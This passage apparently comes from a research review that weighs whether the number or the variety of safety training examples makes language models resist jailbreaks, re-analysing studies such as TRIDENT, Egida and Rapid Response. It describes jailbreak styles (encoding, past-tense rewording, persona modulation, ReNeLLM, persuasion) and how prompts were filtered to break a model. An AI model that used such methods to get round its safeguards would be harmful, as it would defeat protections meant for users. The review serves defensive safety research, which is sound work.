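Training length is the most obvious of the other confounds, and Guan and colleagues point it out. They kept the training recipe fixed, so larger sets also meant more optimization steps (updates to the model's parameters, each after one batch of examples). With 256 pairs in a batch and two passes through the data, 100 pairs give about 2 steps and the full pool gives about 490. After training on 100 pairs, the model had an attack success rate of 34.6%, against 34.9% with no DPO. Two updates could hardly have changed the model, whatever the pairs contained,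 so the left end of the curve is weak evidence of how much 100 examples can teach. Steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because the filtered pairs brought the rate down to 0.3% in about 42 steps.

The two 2023 experiments largely avoid this problem. Between the smallest and largest doses, total training data grew by only about 11% in Meta's experiment and 9% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, because general data made up most of each mixture. But the share of safety data rose from 0 to 10% in Meta's experiment and from 0.5% to 9% in Bianchi and colleagues'. The latter used batches of 128, so with 100 safety examples in the mixture, about half of the batches would contain none, whereas with 2,000 the average batch would contain about twelve. A model might become safer because it is trained on refusals more often, even if the same few are repeated.

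Difficulty can also vary with size. A model learns little from a prompt that it already refuses. If a tenth of the pool is hard for the model, 100 random examples include about ten hard ones and 1,000 include about a hundred, so the curve may reflect the number of hard examples rather than the total. The problem is worse when a developer enlarges a set through later rounds of collection, since people who test a partly trained model look for attacks that still work. Meta gathered more challenging prompts for its RL stage than for SFT, so a curve across both stages would mix count with difficulty. The curve in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* may be flat partly because the training data were successful jailbreaks and so contained few easy prompts.

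In the sweep by Guan and colleagues, the quality of the pairs had the largest effect. With nearly the same number of pairs and training steps, the attack success rate was 25.0% after training on 5,000 unfiltered pairs and 0.3% after training on 5,406 filtered ones. The small filtered set also did far better than the full pool, which was more than eleven times larger. Some of this gain came with more over-refusal, as the model trained on the filtered pairs refused 69% of harmless test prompts, up from 48% before training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the filtered pairs brought the attack success rate to zero, against 12.5% for the full pool, and over-refusal was about 9% with either. Filtering also changes which prompts remain, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the answers.

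A similar result in *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to interpret. On real harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers 90% of the time after training on 14,000 selected safety examples, compared with 78% after standard DPO on 60,000. But training on the smaller set also used a modified version of DPO, so the improvement can't be attributed to data selection alone.

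Even the number of safety examples on a dose curve's horizontal axis can be misleading. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the published Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data by type and found that it included harmless instructions, some with helpful answers and some with needless refusals. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time to general training data, examples of refusing harmful instructions improved safety most. A count of "safety examples" from this data therefore includes many that improve safety less.

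Chance affects both the training and the choice of subset. Guan and colleagues ran each setting three times at 100 and 200 pairs, but only once at larger sizes. The standard deviation at the two small sizes averaged about half a percentage point, which is unsurprising because two or three updates leave little room for runs to diverge. In a separate experiment with roughly 800 to 1,500 pairs per run, they found an average standard deviation of 1.8 points for DPO. With that much variation, the drop from 26.3% to 25.0% between 2,000 and 5,000 unfiltered pairs could easily be noise, although the fall over the whole range could not. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* adds that reruns can also differ in which prompts succeed. Hutter shows that noise grows relative to the remaining error as the training set grows, so a smooth curve may require averaging over many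 runs.

Finally, the test may resemble the training set, and the same models can produce different curves on different tests. In the ten-style example, the fall from 24% to 5.5% assumes that the test weights every style equally. If the test matched the training pool's proportions, attack success would fall only from 9.6% to 5.1%, because the rare styles would hardly count. An attacker who always chose the style the model resisted least would succeed nearly 60% of the time against the model with 20 examples and just under 10% against the model with 200. Meta's scoring is open to this objection because both its test prompts and the reward models that scored the answers came from its own safety program. Guan and colleagues used an outside set of harmful requests, but their sweep had only one attack style, so it can't show whether protection became broader or only stronger against that style.

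### Experiments that separate the causes

Ecologists face a similar problem, because a larger catch of animals nearly always contains more species. They correct for this with rarefaction, which means randomly cutting the larger sample down until the two samples are equal in size or equally complete, and then counting species. Shimadzu shows that these two ways of matching samples can lead to contradictory conclusions, because they respond differently to changes in the number of animals and in the mix of species. Comparing safety sets at equal count likewise tests something different from comparing them at equal coverage.

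Five designs can help separate the causes of jailbreak robustness in safety training. One varies the kinds of examples while keeping their count fixed, and another varies the count while keeping the kinds fixed. The quantity hypothesis predicts that attack success falls mainly with the count, and the coverage hypothesis predicts that it falls mainly with the number of kinds. For the other three designs, the table gives each of the four hypotheses' predictions for the attack success rate, assuming that everything else stays the same.

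| Design | Quantity | Coverage | Both, in different ranges | Something else, such as answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps and kinds, more unique examples | Falls, if new examples teach more than repeats | Little change after the first few of each kind | Falls, then levels off | Little change |
| One kind replaced by more of the others | Little change | Rises on the missing kind | Rises on the missing kind | Little change |
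| Grid of counts and kinds | Only the count matters | Only the number of kinds matters | Count matters when kinds have few examples, variety when they have many | Neither matters much |

Fixing the total number of examples removes the central confound, but it leaves fewer examples of each kind as variety increases. If 3,000 examples are split evenly, ten kinds get 300 each, while 1,000 kinds get only three each. A varied set could then do worse simply because it has too few examples of each kind.

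In a fixed-count experiment, the benefit of matching the test can also be mistaken for the benefit of variety. Bianchi and colleagues compared safety sets made of questions, of instructions, and of half each. Against malicious instructions, the question-only set protected least, while the mixed set did relatively well with half as many instructions as the instruction-only set. The mixed set may have done well because it included the form used in the test, rather than because of its coverage, since the instruction-only set also did well and was just as uniform as the question-only set.

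The most direct test of quantity is to vary the number of examples while keeping the kinds fixed. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) did this with 20, 50 and 100 examples in each of four harm categories. It also helps to plot results for each kind of prompt separately, because a single curve can hide differences between them, as Tan and colleagues' results show. They varied the amount of safety data alongside about 260,000 general examples. For prompts with malicious intent but no openly dangerous content, the share of safe answers rose and then levelled off. For prompts with dangerous content but no malicious intent, it was still rising at the largest amounts. They attribute this to a model needing knowledge to recognize dangerous content, which safety training is a poor way of supplying.

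This design is hard to interpret because any kind of example can be divided into narrower kinds. A hundred new fraud examples may include investment scams, fake charities and forged invoices that the first hundred lacked. If attack success falls, a supporter of the coverage hypothesis can still attribute the drop to coverage, since the new examples added narrower kinds. The hypothesis becomes testable only if the experimenter names the kinds beforehand or adds examples deliberately close to existing ones.

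To remove training length as a cause, an experimenter can fix the number of steps and let smaller sets repeat. In the sweep by Guan and colleagues, training the 100-pair model would then have taken about 490 steps and repeated each pair about 1,260 times. This would be a fairer test of what a model can learn from 100 pairs, but it might memorize them from so much repetition. Comparing a narrower range of sizes, such as 5,000 and 20,000 pairs, would avoid most of that problem.

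Leaving out one kind of example at a time shows which kinds the model needs. *HyperSafe* (2026), which describes a way to restore safety to fine-tuned models, left out groups of ordinary tasks rather than harms. With all 18 task domains in the training data, the rate of harmful answers was 0.05%. Removing dialogue, mathematics and code, or reading tasks left it at or below 0.15%, but removing instruction-following tasks raised it to 4.88%. Removing instruction following took away six domains, while the other removals took away two or three, so the experiment changed the amount of variety as well as the kind. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that one kind mattered far more than the others. Replacing the missing examples with more of the remaining kinds would keep the number of examples constant, but not the number of kinds.

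A factorial grid varies two properties independently and tests every combination. In the ten-style example, an experimenter could train on 20 or 200 examples, taken either from one style or evenly from all ten. If one example per style is enough, attack success averages 54.5% with one style and 5% with ten, at either count. If every example helps equally, it averages 23.4% with 20 examples and 5.5% with 200, however many styles there are. An ordinary dose curve moves from small, narrow sets to large, broad ones, so it omits the small, broad set and the large, narrow set needed to distinguish the two explanations.

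The same approach can separate the number of safety examples from their share of the data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested every combination of six harmful-prompt counts, from 8 to 128, and four ratios of harmless to harmful prompts. The number of harmful prompts can therefore vary while their share stays constant, and vice versa.

Pham and colleagues came closer to varying count and diversity separately. They added between 50 and 1,000 examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data to 20,000 general ones, choosing them either at random or evenly across harm categories. As the count rose, the attack success rate fell from 50.7% to 7.1% with random choice and from 49.5% to 6.4% with even choice. The largest gap between the two methods was 4 points, at 150 examples, where the random runs varied by about 3.7 points. Balancing the harm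 categories thus barely changed the curve, which is evidence against the idea that uneven categories were producing it.

The result is much weaker evidence against coverage. The scheme had 14 categories, and if the pool were evenly spread across them, 50 random examples would already include 13.7 on average. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how evenly they represented the categories, and neither controlled for attack style. Safety data also grew from 0.25% to 4.8% of the mixture, so its share remains a possible cause. To test coverage, the grid would need sets limited to one or two categories at every count, with safety data's share of the mixture held constant.

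## With the number of examples fixed, does a more varied set protect better?

Two experiments from 2025 varied the diversity of safety training examples and reached opposite conclusions. Wu and colleagues credited diversity for the protection, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues considered the number of examples more important. Both could be right, since their experiments were designed very differently, but each conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

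### TRIDENT at 3,000 examples

Wu and colleagues generated their data almost without human help. They used an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B to write realistic scenarios for each of Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories. From each scenario, the model generated a persona with an occupation, a personality and a life history, then more personas connected to the first. Wu and colleagues hoped these additional personas would help cover harms outside the 14 categories. The model then wrote harmful requests in the voice of each persona, so a politician's request reads differently from a hacker's. Llama Guard removed requests it classified as safe, a BLEU filter removed those too similar to earlier ones, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe answers. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, has 26,311 examples that vary in wording and harm but do not deliberately disguise the requests.

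TRIDENT-EDGE has 18,773 examples. To make it, the researchers rewrote each request using six attack methods: encoding, embedding in code, translation into a less common language, rewording in the past tense, persona modulation (fitting the request to a character) and ReNeLLM, which paraphrases, restructures and misspells the request. They picked one version at random and used it if it got past Llama-3.1-8B.

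In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned separately on TRIDENT-EDGE and on each of six earlier datasets. Every training set had 3,000 examples, to match the smallest dataset, AART. Each run made seven passes through the data and used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model.

| Test | Untrained | Best of the six earlier datasets | TRIDENT-EDGE | Known link to a training set |
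|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 6% (Safe-RLHF) | 3% | TRIDENT-EDGE includes past-tense rewriting |
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | 44% | 14% (WildBreak) | 9% | TRIDENT-EDGE includes persona modulation |
| EdgeBench | 85% | 21% (WildBreak) | 18% | Prompts come from TRIDENT-EDGE |
| BaseBench | 18% | 2% (AART) | 2% | Prompts come from four of the earlier datasets |
| HarmBench | 19% | 1% (AttaQ) | 2% | – |
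| StrongREJECT | 25% | 7% (AttaQ, WildBreak) | 9% | – |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 6% (WildBreak) | 8% | – |

TRIDENT-EDGE had the lowest attack success rate outright on three tests, and all three share a disguise or a source with its training data. On the other four, it tied for first once and finished one or two points behind the leader three times. The leader changes from test to test, so comparing averages is fairer to TRIDENT-EDGE. Over those four tests, it still had a small lead, with an average attack success rate of 5.3%, compared with 6.8% for both AART and AttaQ and 7.5% for WildBreak. The ranking also depends a little on the score, since WildBreak did slightly better than TRIDENT-EDGE on EdgeBench when Wu and colleagues averaged the harmfulness of all the answers instead of counting the worst.

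The lead was larger on two other models. Gemma-7B had an attack success rate of 18% on StrongREJECT after training on TRIDENT-EDGE, compared with 49% after WildBreak. Mistral-7B had rates of 8% and 15%. These results are the best evidence for TRIDENT-EDGE, because StrongREJECT has no known link to TRIDENT-EDGE's training data and the dataset was filtered using a different model. They don't show which property of the dataset was responsible for the lead.

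TRIDENT-CORE complicates the case for diversity. It was more varied than the earlier datasets on most measures of wording and harm, and Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 of its examples. On the four tests with no link to TRIDENT-EDGE, the resulting model's average attack success rate was 12.3%, nearly twice the rate after training on AART or AttaQ, although the safe answers for all three sets came from the same procedure. The figures come from separate experiments, but the untrained model's scores on these four tests are identical in both. So varied wording and harms alone did not make a better training set. AART and AttaQ may have had an advantage on BaseBench, which draws on both, but they also did better on HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

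### Removing one kind of variety at a time

Wu and colleagues also ran three ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. To test the effect of varied wording, they made two repetitive versions of TRIDENT-CORE. One contained the requests with the highest Self-BLEU. For the other, a model rewrote requests in simpler words while keeping their intent. All three sets had 3,000 examples. The average attack success rate across seven tests was 27% before training, 19% after training on either repetitive set, and 12% after training on the original.

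The rewritten set gives a better comparison than the set of similar requests, because selecting similar requests probably also narrows the range of harms. Training on the rewritten set did not lower attack success on HarmBench (20%, compared with 19% for the untrained model), while training on the original set lowered it to 13%. But the simpler wording may also have made the harm more obvious. The model would then have had less practice with harmful requests that are hard to recognize, and the gap between the two sets would reflect the difficulty of the examples as well as their variety.

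To test the effect of covering more harm categories, the researchers compared a training set drawn from only two of the 14 categories with one drawn from all of them. They limited requests to between 20 and 50 tokens to keep the wording comparable. The narrow set protected somewhat better in its own two categories and worse in the others, as the coverage hypothesis predicts when more examples of one kind replace examples of another. If the two sets were the same size, the narrow one had about seven times as many examples in each of its two categories, yet its advantage there was modest. The model trained on the narrow set also did better than the untrained model in the categories that set lacked, so some protection carried over. All the test prompts came from TRIDENT-CORE, so the experiment shows the value of covering a category when later requests resemble the training examples.

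The third ablation varied attack style. Wu and colleagues rewrote a sample of TRIDENT-CORE entirely in the past tense and, separately, entirely with ReNeLLM. They then took the versions of the same requests in TRIDENT-EDGE, which mixes the six methods.

| Test | Untrained | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, with persona modulation | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
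| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| SC-Safety | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The AdvBench result shows the benefit of training on the attack style used in the test, but not whether variety itself helps. The mixture cut attack success to 9%, while training on past-tense requests alone left the model slightly easier to attack than no training did. But these AdvBench prompts used persona modulation, which was in the mixture and in neither of the single-style sets. A set made entirely with persona modulation might have protected just as well, and Wu and colleagues did not include one.

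The XSTest result is harder to explain by overlap. Only about a sixth of the mixture would have been in the past tense, yet it protected better against past-tense prompts than a set made entirely of them. One explanation is that learning to recognize a request in one style helps the model recognize requests in others. Another is that the mixture's examples were harder, since its prompts had jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Wu and colleagues then trained. The paper describes no such filter for the two single-style sets.

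The filter clearly made the prompts more effective as attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked seven models with each of the six methods separately, then with TRIDENT-EDGE. On Llama-3.0-8B, the separate methods succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time, while TRIDENT-EDGE succeeded 81% of the time. Each TRIDENT-EDGE prompt uses one of those methods, chosen at random, so an unfiltered mixture should succeed close to 34% of the time, the average for the six methods. TRIDENT-EDGE succeeded more often than any single method on all seven models. Wu and colleagues credit the combination of tactics, but selecting the prompts that worked is a simpler explanation.

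The style ablation therefore compares hard, mixed examples with easier, uniform ones. It also has no stated sample size, though the matched requests suggest that the sets were about equal in size. On the five tests without a known overlap, the mixture beat the better of the two single-style sets by 0 to 8 points, with an average of about 5. Some of that gain may well come from variety, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

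### Egida and unseen attacks

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues designed their dataset, Egida, to keep training and testing apart. They labelled its requests with 27 narrow topics, grouped these into nine broad ones, and used six for training and three for testing. They also split the attack styles between training and testing. No test topic or exact style appears in training, but the separation isn't complete, because two variants of ReNeLLM are in the training set and a third is in the test set.

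They used DPO to train the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct. All four had already gone through safety training. Because each model trained only on prompts it had answered unsafely, the four training sets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 pairs.

In the volume experiment, attack success fell as the number of pairs grew, eventually by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved at a roughly constant rate. Safety also depended heavily on the starting model. With 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times its size.

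Egida contains each request in many disguises, and all the versions share the same preferred answer. Enlarging the training set in this experiment therefore added more combinations of familiar requests and familiar disguises. This brought some variety, but much less than thousands of new requests would.

Training on more examples also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of harmless test prompts after training on about 4,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then added data from other sources to build sets of up to 100,000 examples. After training on 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder one, whereas Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that can count an apologetic answer as a refusal.

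To test variety, they trained on subsets with 1, 2, 4 or 6 broad topics and with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles. The training set has 11 named styles, so the twelfth is presumably the undisguised request. Greater variety reduced attack success in some cases, but not significantly. They concluded that variety "helps with robustness but is not fundamental".

It is doubtful that this experiment held the number of examples fixed. The fuller results appear in two sets of charts in an appendix, and the captions describe a growing number of samples taken from a growing number of topics or styles. The paper doesn't state that the counts were equal at each level of variety. If the number of examples and their variety rose together, either could have caused an improvement, and a lack of improvement would suggest that neither helped over that range. The experiment then wouldn't support the claim that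 volume matters more than variety.

If the charts allow comparisons at equal counts, those comparisons must use small sets. If the pairs were spread evenly over 12 styles, the largest of the four training sets would have about 530 per style and the smallest about 180. The real distribution is probably uneven, since some styles break a model far more often than others. Even so, a one-style set could probably match a 12-style set in size only at several hundred pairs, far fewer than the 2,000 that brought most of the gain.

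The result is also limited as evidence about coverage, because every subset, however varied, lacked the three test topics and all the test styles. The coverage hypothesis predicts improvement mainly on the kinds of attack that a set adds, so it predicts little change here. The result counts more against the stronger claim that seeing many kinds of attack teaches a model to refuse kinds it has never seen.

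The volume result is harder for the coverage hypothesis to explain. Adding more pairs of kinds already in the training set made attacks of kinds missing from it less successful. With only six topics and 12 styles, a few hundred random pairs should include nearly all of the common ones, so new broad kinds can't explain much of the improvement after that. New combinations of topic and style, or simply longer training, might explain it.

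### Balanced categories or clear refusals?

Pham and colleagues compared sets of equal size. They chose examples at random or evenly across harm categories, which gave nearly the same results, and also tried five other methods. One chose evenly across categories but took only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Another embedded the examples and took those nearest the centre of each category, which favored typical examples over unusual ones. The table gives the attack success rates on Llama 2 7B for the four methods described here.

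| Safety examples | Random | Even across categories | Even, refusals only | Most typical of each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

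Averaged over the seven sizes, an even spread across categories lowered attack success by 1.3 points, and restricting that even spread to refusals lowered it by a further 2.0. The behavior the examples taught therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as how evenly they covered the harms. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 1,000 had a much larger effect, reducing attack success by between 39 and 44 points with each method in the table. The reported ranges for random choice and for even refusals overlap at every size except 150 examples.

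Typical examples did much better than random ones at 100 examples and slightly worse from 250 onwards. This fits the mixed account, in which a model first needs clear examples of each kind and later gains more from a wider range. The evidence is thin because Pham and colleagues ran this method only once at each size. When they limited the method to refusals, attack success rose from 13.1% at 250 examples to 15.2% at 350, which suggests that single runs are noisy.

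In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, a conference version of the same study, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared randomly chosen examples with refusals balanced across categories, using 50 and 100 examples on four other models. The balanced refusals led to less harmful answers on all four. The comparison doesn't show whether the balance of categories or the type of answer helped, because the method changes both. The study's headline claim is a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, but that reduction matches a run with 100 safety examples, which would be 0.5% of the 20,000 general ones.

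### Replacing 110,800 examples

The largest fixed-count comparison is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Its main experiments used one-billion-parameter models and Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe. The recipe's SFT data contain 866,138 examples, of which 110,800 concern safety. WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, and WildGuardMix each supply about 50,000 of the safety examples, and a smaller dataset supplies the rest. The researchers replaced all the safety examples with 110,800 from five other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts at 52,123. They did not change the general data or the DPO stage.

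Models trained on the original safety data failed to refuse 49% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for models trained on the replacement. Both sets had the same number of examples, so quantity can't explain the change. Coverage of attack styles isn't an obvious explanation either, because the replacement removed WildJailbreak. The researchers had predicted that the models would become more vulnerable.

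The paper does not measure the diversity of the two sets, and they differ in other ways. The original set had 225 harmful answers and the replacement had none. The original also included about 10,000 refusals of harmless prompts, which might be expected to make models more cautious. One possible explanation is that WildJailbreak's harmless prompts taught the models to answer elaborately disguised requests, but the experiment didn't test this.

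The real improvement may be smaller than 24 points, because the judge model often misclassified refusals as answers. Human labelers agreed with about 53% of its non-refusal labels across the models trained on the original data, compared with about 76% for the replacement. Correcting for this would give rates of roughly 26% and 19%. The correction is uncertain because the samples are small and the first figure is an average over models with many different pretraining datasets.

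The swap also changed which prompts succeeded. For each prompt, the researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse in 20 attempts, then correlated these rates between models. The correlation averaged 0.81 between two models pretrained separately on the same data and given the same safety training, but was 0.56 between two models from the same pretraining run given different safety data.

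Almost all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak test prompts, where the correlation was 0.39. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks it was 0.82, slightly higher than for separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. These correlations compare which prompts succeeded and don't measure the fall in the average success rate. The most likely reason for the difference is that the original set included WildJailbreak's training prompts, so removing them affected similar test prompts most. If so, the choice of examples strongly affected which similar attacks succeeded and had much less effect on which other attacks did.

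### How much could be chance?

The same experiments give a rare estimate of how much a safety score varies by chance. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 final models. Among models with the same pretraining data, the average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points due to the pretraining run and 2.1 due to the order of post-training examples. Together these give a standard error of 3.44 points for a single model.

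An ablation compares two models, and both contribute noise. If they start from the same pretrained model, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points. Chance alone would then produce a difference of more than about 6 points one time in twenty. For models from separate pretraining runs, the same calculation gives about 9.5 points.

Wu and colleagues report one figure for each dataset and test, with no measure of spread. Their 27-point gap on AdvBench between the mixture and ReNeLLM alone is far too large to be noise of this size. The average gap of about 5 points on the five tests without known overlap is less certain. Agreement among those tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the figures for a training set come from one model, and a lucky training run could improve its results on every test. The noise estimates are only a rough guide, since they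 come from much smaller models with far more post-training data, and LoRA training on 3,000 examples could vary more or less.

Conclusions about particular attack styles are even less likely to transfer to other models. The researchers ranked 91 attack templates on each of their models. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of cases after a new post-training run, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues likewise found that the most successful styles differed among their four models, even within a model family. An ablation on one pretrained model can therefore show that a style matters for that model, but not that it matters for others.

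### Why TRIDENT and Egida disagree

The two experiments differ in at least five ways that could affect how much variety helps.

| | TRIDENT | Egida |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B without safety training | Four models with safety training |
| Training method | SFT on safe answers | DPO with the model's own unsafe answers as the rejected ones |
| Prompts chosen because they broke the model | Only in the style mixture | In every training set |
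| Attack styles in the tests | Some also in training | None exactly the same as in training |
| Range of variety | 2 or 14 harm categories, one method or six | 1 to 6 topics, 1 to 12 styles |

Test overlap is the explanation with the most direct support. TRIDENT-EDGE beat the earlier datasets outright only on tests linked to its own training data, and its lead over the single-style sets was largest on tests that used a style those sets lacked. Egida's tests gave no such advantage to any subset. Both results would be expected if models learn mainly about the kinds of examples they see in training.

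The difficulty of the prompts may matter as much as their variety. Filtering made TRIDENT-EDGE's prompts much more effective attacks, but only the mixture was filtered, whereas every set in Egida consisted of prompts that had jailbroken the model. If training on harder prompts protects better, that benefit would look like a benefit of variety in TRIDENT and would cancel out in Egida. This explanation is conjecture, because neither paper compared filtered and unfiltered prompts at the same level of variety.

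A model's earlier safety training could also reduce the value of variety. In Wu and colleagues' attacks, each of the six methods succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time on the safety-trained chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. A model like this already refuses most disguised requests, so further training may mainly strengthen what it has learned. A model without safety training has to learn which requests to refuse from the new examples, so gaps in those examples could do more damage. The difference in resistance between the two kinds of model is well supported, but its effect on the value of variety is a guess.

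There is even less evidence about the training method. Using the model's own unsafe answers, as in Egida, could make each pair informative enough that a few kinds of examples are sufficient. But none of these experiments compared SFT and DPO on the same prompts and starting model, so the method's contribution is unknown.

A narrow range of attack styles can't be why Egida found so little effect, because its range was wider than TRIDENT's. The ranges of harms are harder to compare, because most of Egida's broad topics combine two or more narrower ones. Violent crimes, for example, includes terrorism and cruelty to animals. A subset with one topic could therefore already be fairly varied, leaving less for the other five to add.

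## With the variety fixed, do additional or repeated examples help?

Comparing sets of equal size doesn't show whether more examples help once a set already contains the kinds that matter. That depends on what the extra examples are. A developer with 100 fraud requests could write 100 new ones, train on the same 100 twice as often, or have a language model reword each one slightly. All three double the example count, but new requests can teach the model more about fraud, while exact repeats only give it more practice on the same requests. The reworded requests are more useful than exact repeats but less useful than new ones.

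### New examples of a known attack style

The clearest evidence that new examples help comes from a guard classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block an attack style after seeing it succeed only once. They used six styles, including encoding, nested tasks and long conversations that lead gradually to a forbidden subject. For each style, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarized the strategy behind one successful prompt, then wrote up to 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, then used it to screen prompts sent to GPT-4o and two small open models.

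After training, the average attack success rate was more than 240 times lower on fresh prompts in the same six styles. On altered versions of the styles, such as a different code or added misspellings, it was more than 15 times lower. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse no more harmless prompts than before, and refusals on their harmless test rose only slightly. That test may understate the increase on other harmless prompts, since its prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the harmless training prompts. Newer models have replaced all the models in the experiment, but its design is still useful because it separates the effect of new examples from the effect of repeats.

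Peng and colleagues raised the number of variants per style from 0 to 1,000, always starting from one real attack. They repeated the smaller sets until they were as large as the full one, so every guard trained for about the same number of steps, which removes the training-length problem that affects most dose curves. With no variants, the guard saw the same six prompts about 1,000 times each, and attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered styles. With 1,000 variants per style, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

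Unique examples therefore helped far more than repeats, even though the list of attack styles never changed. Most of the remaining successful attacks must have used the altered versions. A 240-fold cut leaves a success rate of at most 0.4% on the original styles, so if the two tests count equally, the rate on the altered ones was at least 2.2%.

The result is weaker as evidence for quantity alone, because the variants also increased the variety of harmful requests. Each variant was meant to apply the same strategy to a different request, and Peng and colleagues spread the variants evenly over many requests. Without variants, each style appeared with only one request, so the guard could have learned to recognize that request instead of the style. In the bookshop example, this would mean going from one quiz question about one novel to 1,000 questions about novels, plays, films and television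 series, so that the style stays the same while the range of stories and wordings grows.

New harm categories probably can't explain the whole improvement, since a few dozen evenly spread variants would include most of the broad categories. New wordings and narrower kinds of harm could explain much more of it. A cleaner test would compare one variant per harmful request with ten, using the same requests and the same number of training steps.

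The experiment also found evidence for the value of variety within a style. Most of the defenses improved when the developer had seen up to 25 real attacks per style instead of one, even though the number of generated variants stayed at 1,000 per style. The real attacks added little to the size of the set, so much of the benefit probably came from giving the generating model more than one example to imitate.

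The tests also shared much of their subject matter with the training data. Peng and colleagues drew separate sets of 100 requests from AdvBench for training and for each of the two tests, but AdvBench has so many near-duplicates that a test request could easily have been very similar to one in training. Some of the guard's success may therefore come from recognizing familiar harms, particularly on the altered styles, which disguised the same kinds of request in new ways.

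More variants helped some defenses more than others. The attack success rate fell about ninefold against the fine-tuned guard and roughly halved against two simpler methods, a set of text-matching patterns and a small classifier trained on embeddings. A method that had a language model write a protective reminder to add to each prompt barely improved. So when extra examples don't improve a defense, it may be because the method can't use them rather than because they contain nothing new.

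The quality of the variants mattered less than their number. Replacing the weakest generating model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by about 40% for the fine-tuned guard, and the improvement was not steady across that range. Some variants were plainly poor, including a supposedly harmful request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Some examples of this kind evidently did little harm to the guard.

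### When more of the same stops helping

A result in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* seems to contradict this, since training on 25% to 50% of the jailbreak samples usually protected about as well as training on all of them. A mixture-of-experts model is made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method retrains only the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, about 10% to 15% in each layer, and then adjusts the router. The researchers tested different amounts of data on two models, using attacks that reverse text, nest a request inside a story, or argue for it persuasively.

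The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different ranges. Peng and colleagues started with one unique example per style. The mixture-of-experts experiment used AdvBench's 520 requests and held out 100 for testing, which left at most 420 for training. If each request had one disguised version per style, a quarter of the set would contain up to about 105 examples per style. Going from 1 example to 1,000 could help a great deal while going from 105 to 420 added little.

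Duplication makes the second range narrower still. Removing near-duplicates at the similarity threshold of 0.9 that Golchin and Wetter used leaves only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. A random quarter of the training requests could therefore contain close matches for a large share of the rest, and many of the additional examples would be near-duplicates with the same disguise. The curve may be flat more because AdvBench is repetitive than because a model needs few examples.

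The scores also had little room to rise. On both models, training on a single style with all the data produced safe answers to every test prompt in that style. Even retraining randomly chosen experts achieved this, though it made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. A test this easy to pass can't be used to measure the value of the last few hundred examples, but a harder one might be.

The exceptions came mainly from the persuasive style, whose results fluctuated when less data was used. Persuasion worked on the smaller model only about half the time, and the researchers trained only on prompts that had worked, so a quarter of the set could have been as few as 50 examples. Persuasive prompts may also vary more than reversed text, which always follows the same rule. Either would make a small sample less reliable, and the second would mean that the number of examples a style needs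 depends on how varied it is.

Together, these results fit the account in which the number of examples and their coverage both matter, but in different ranges. Egida's volume curve has a similar shape, with most of the gain coming from the first 2,000 pairs. A proper test of that account would require predicting where the curve levels off, which none of the three experiments did.

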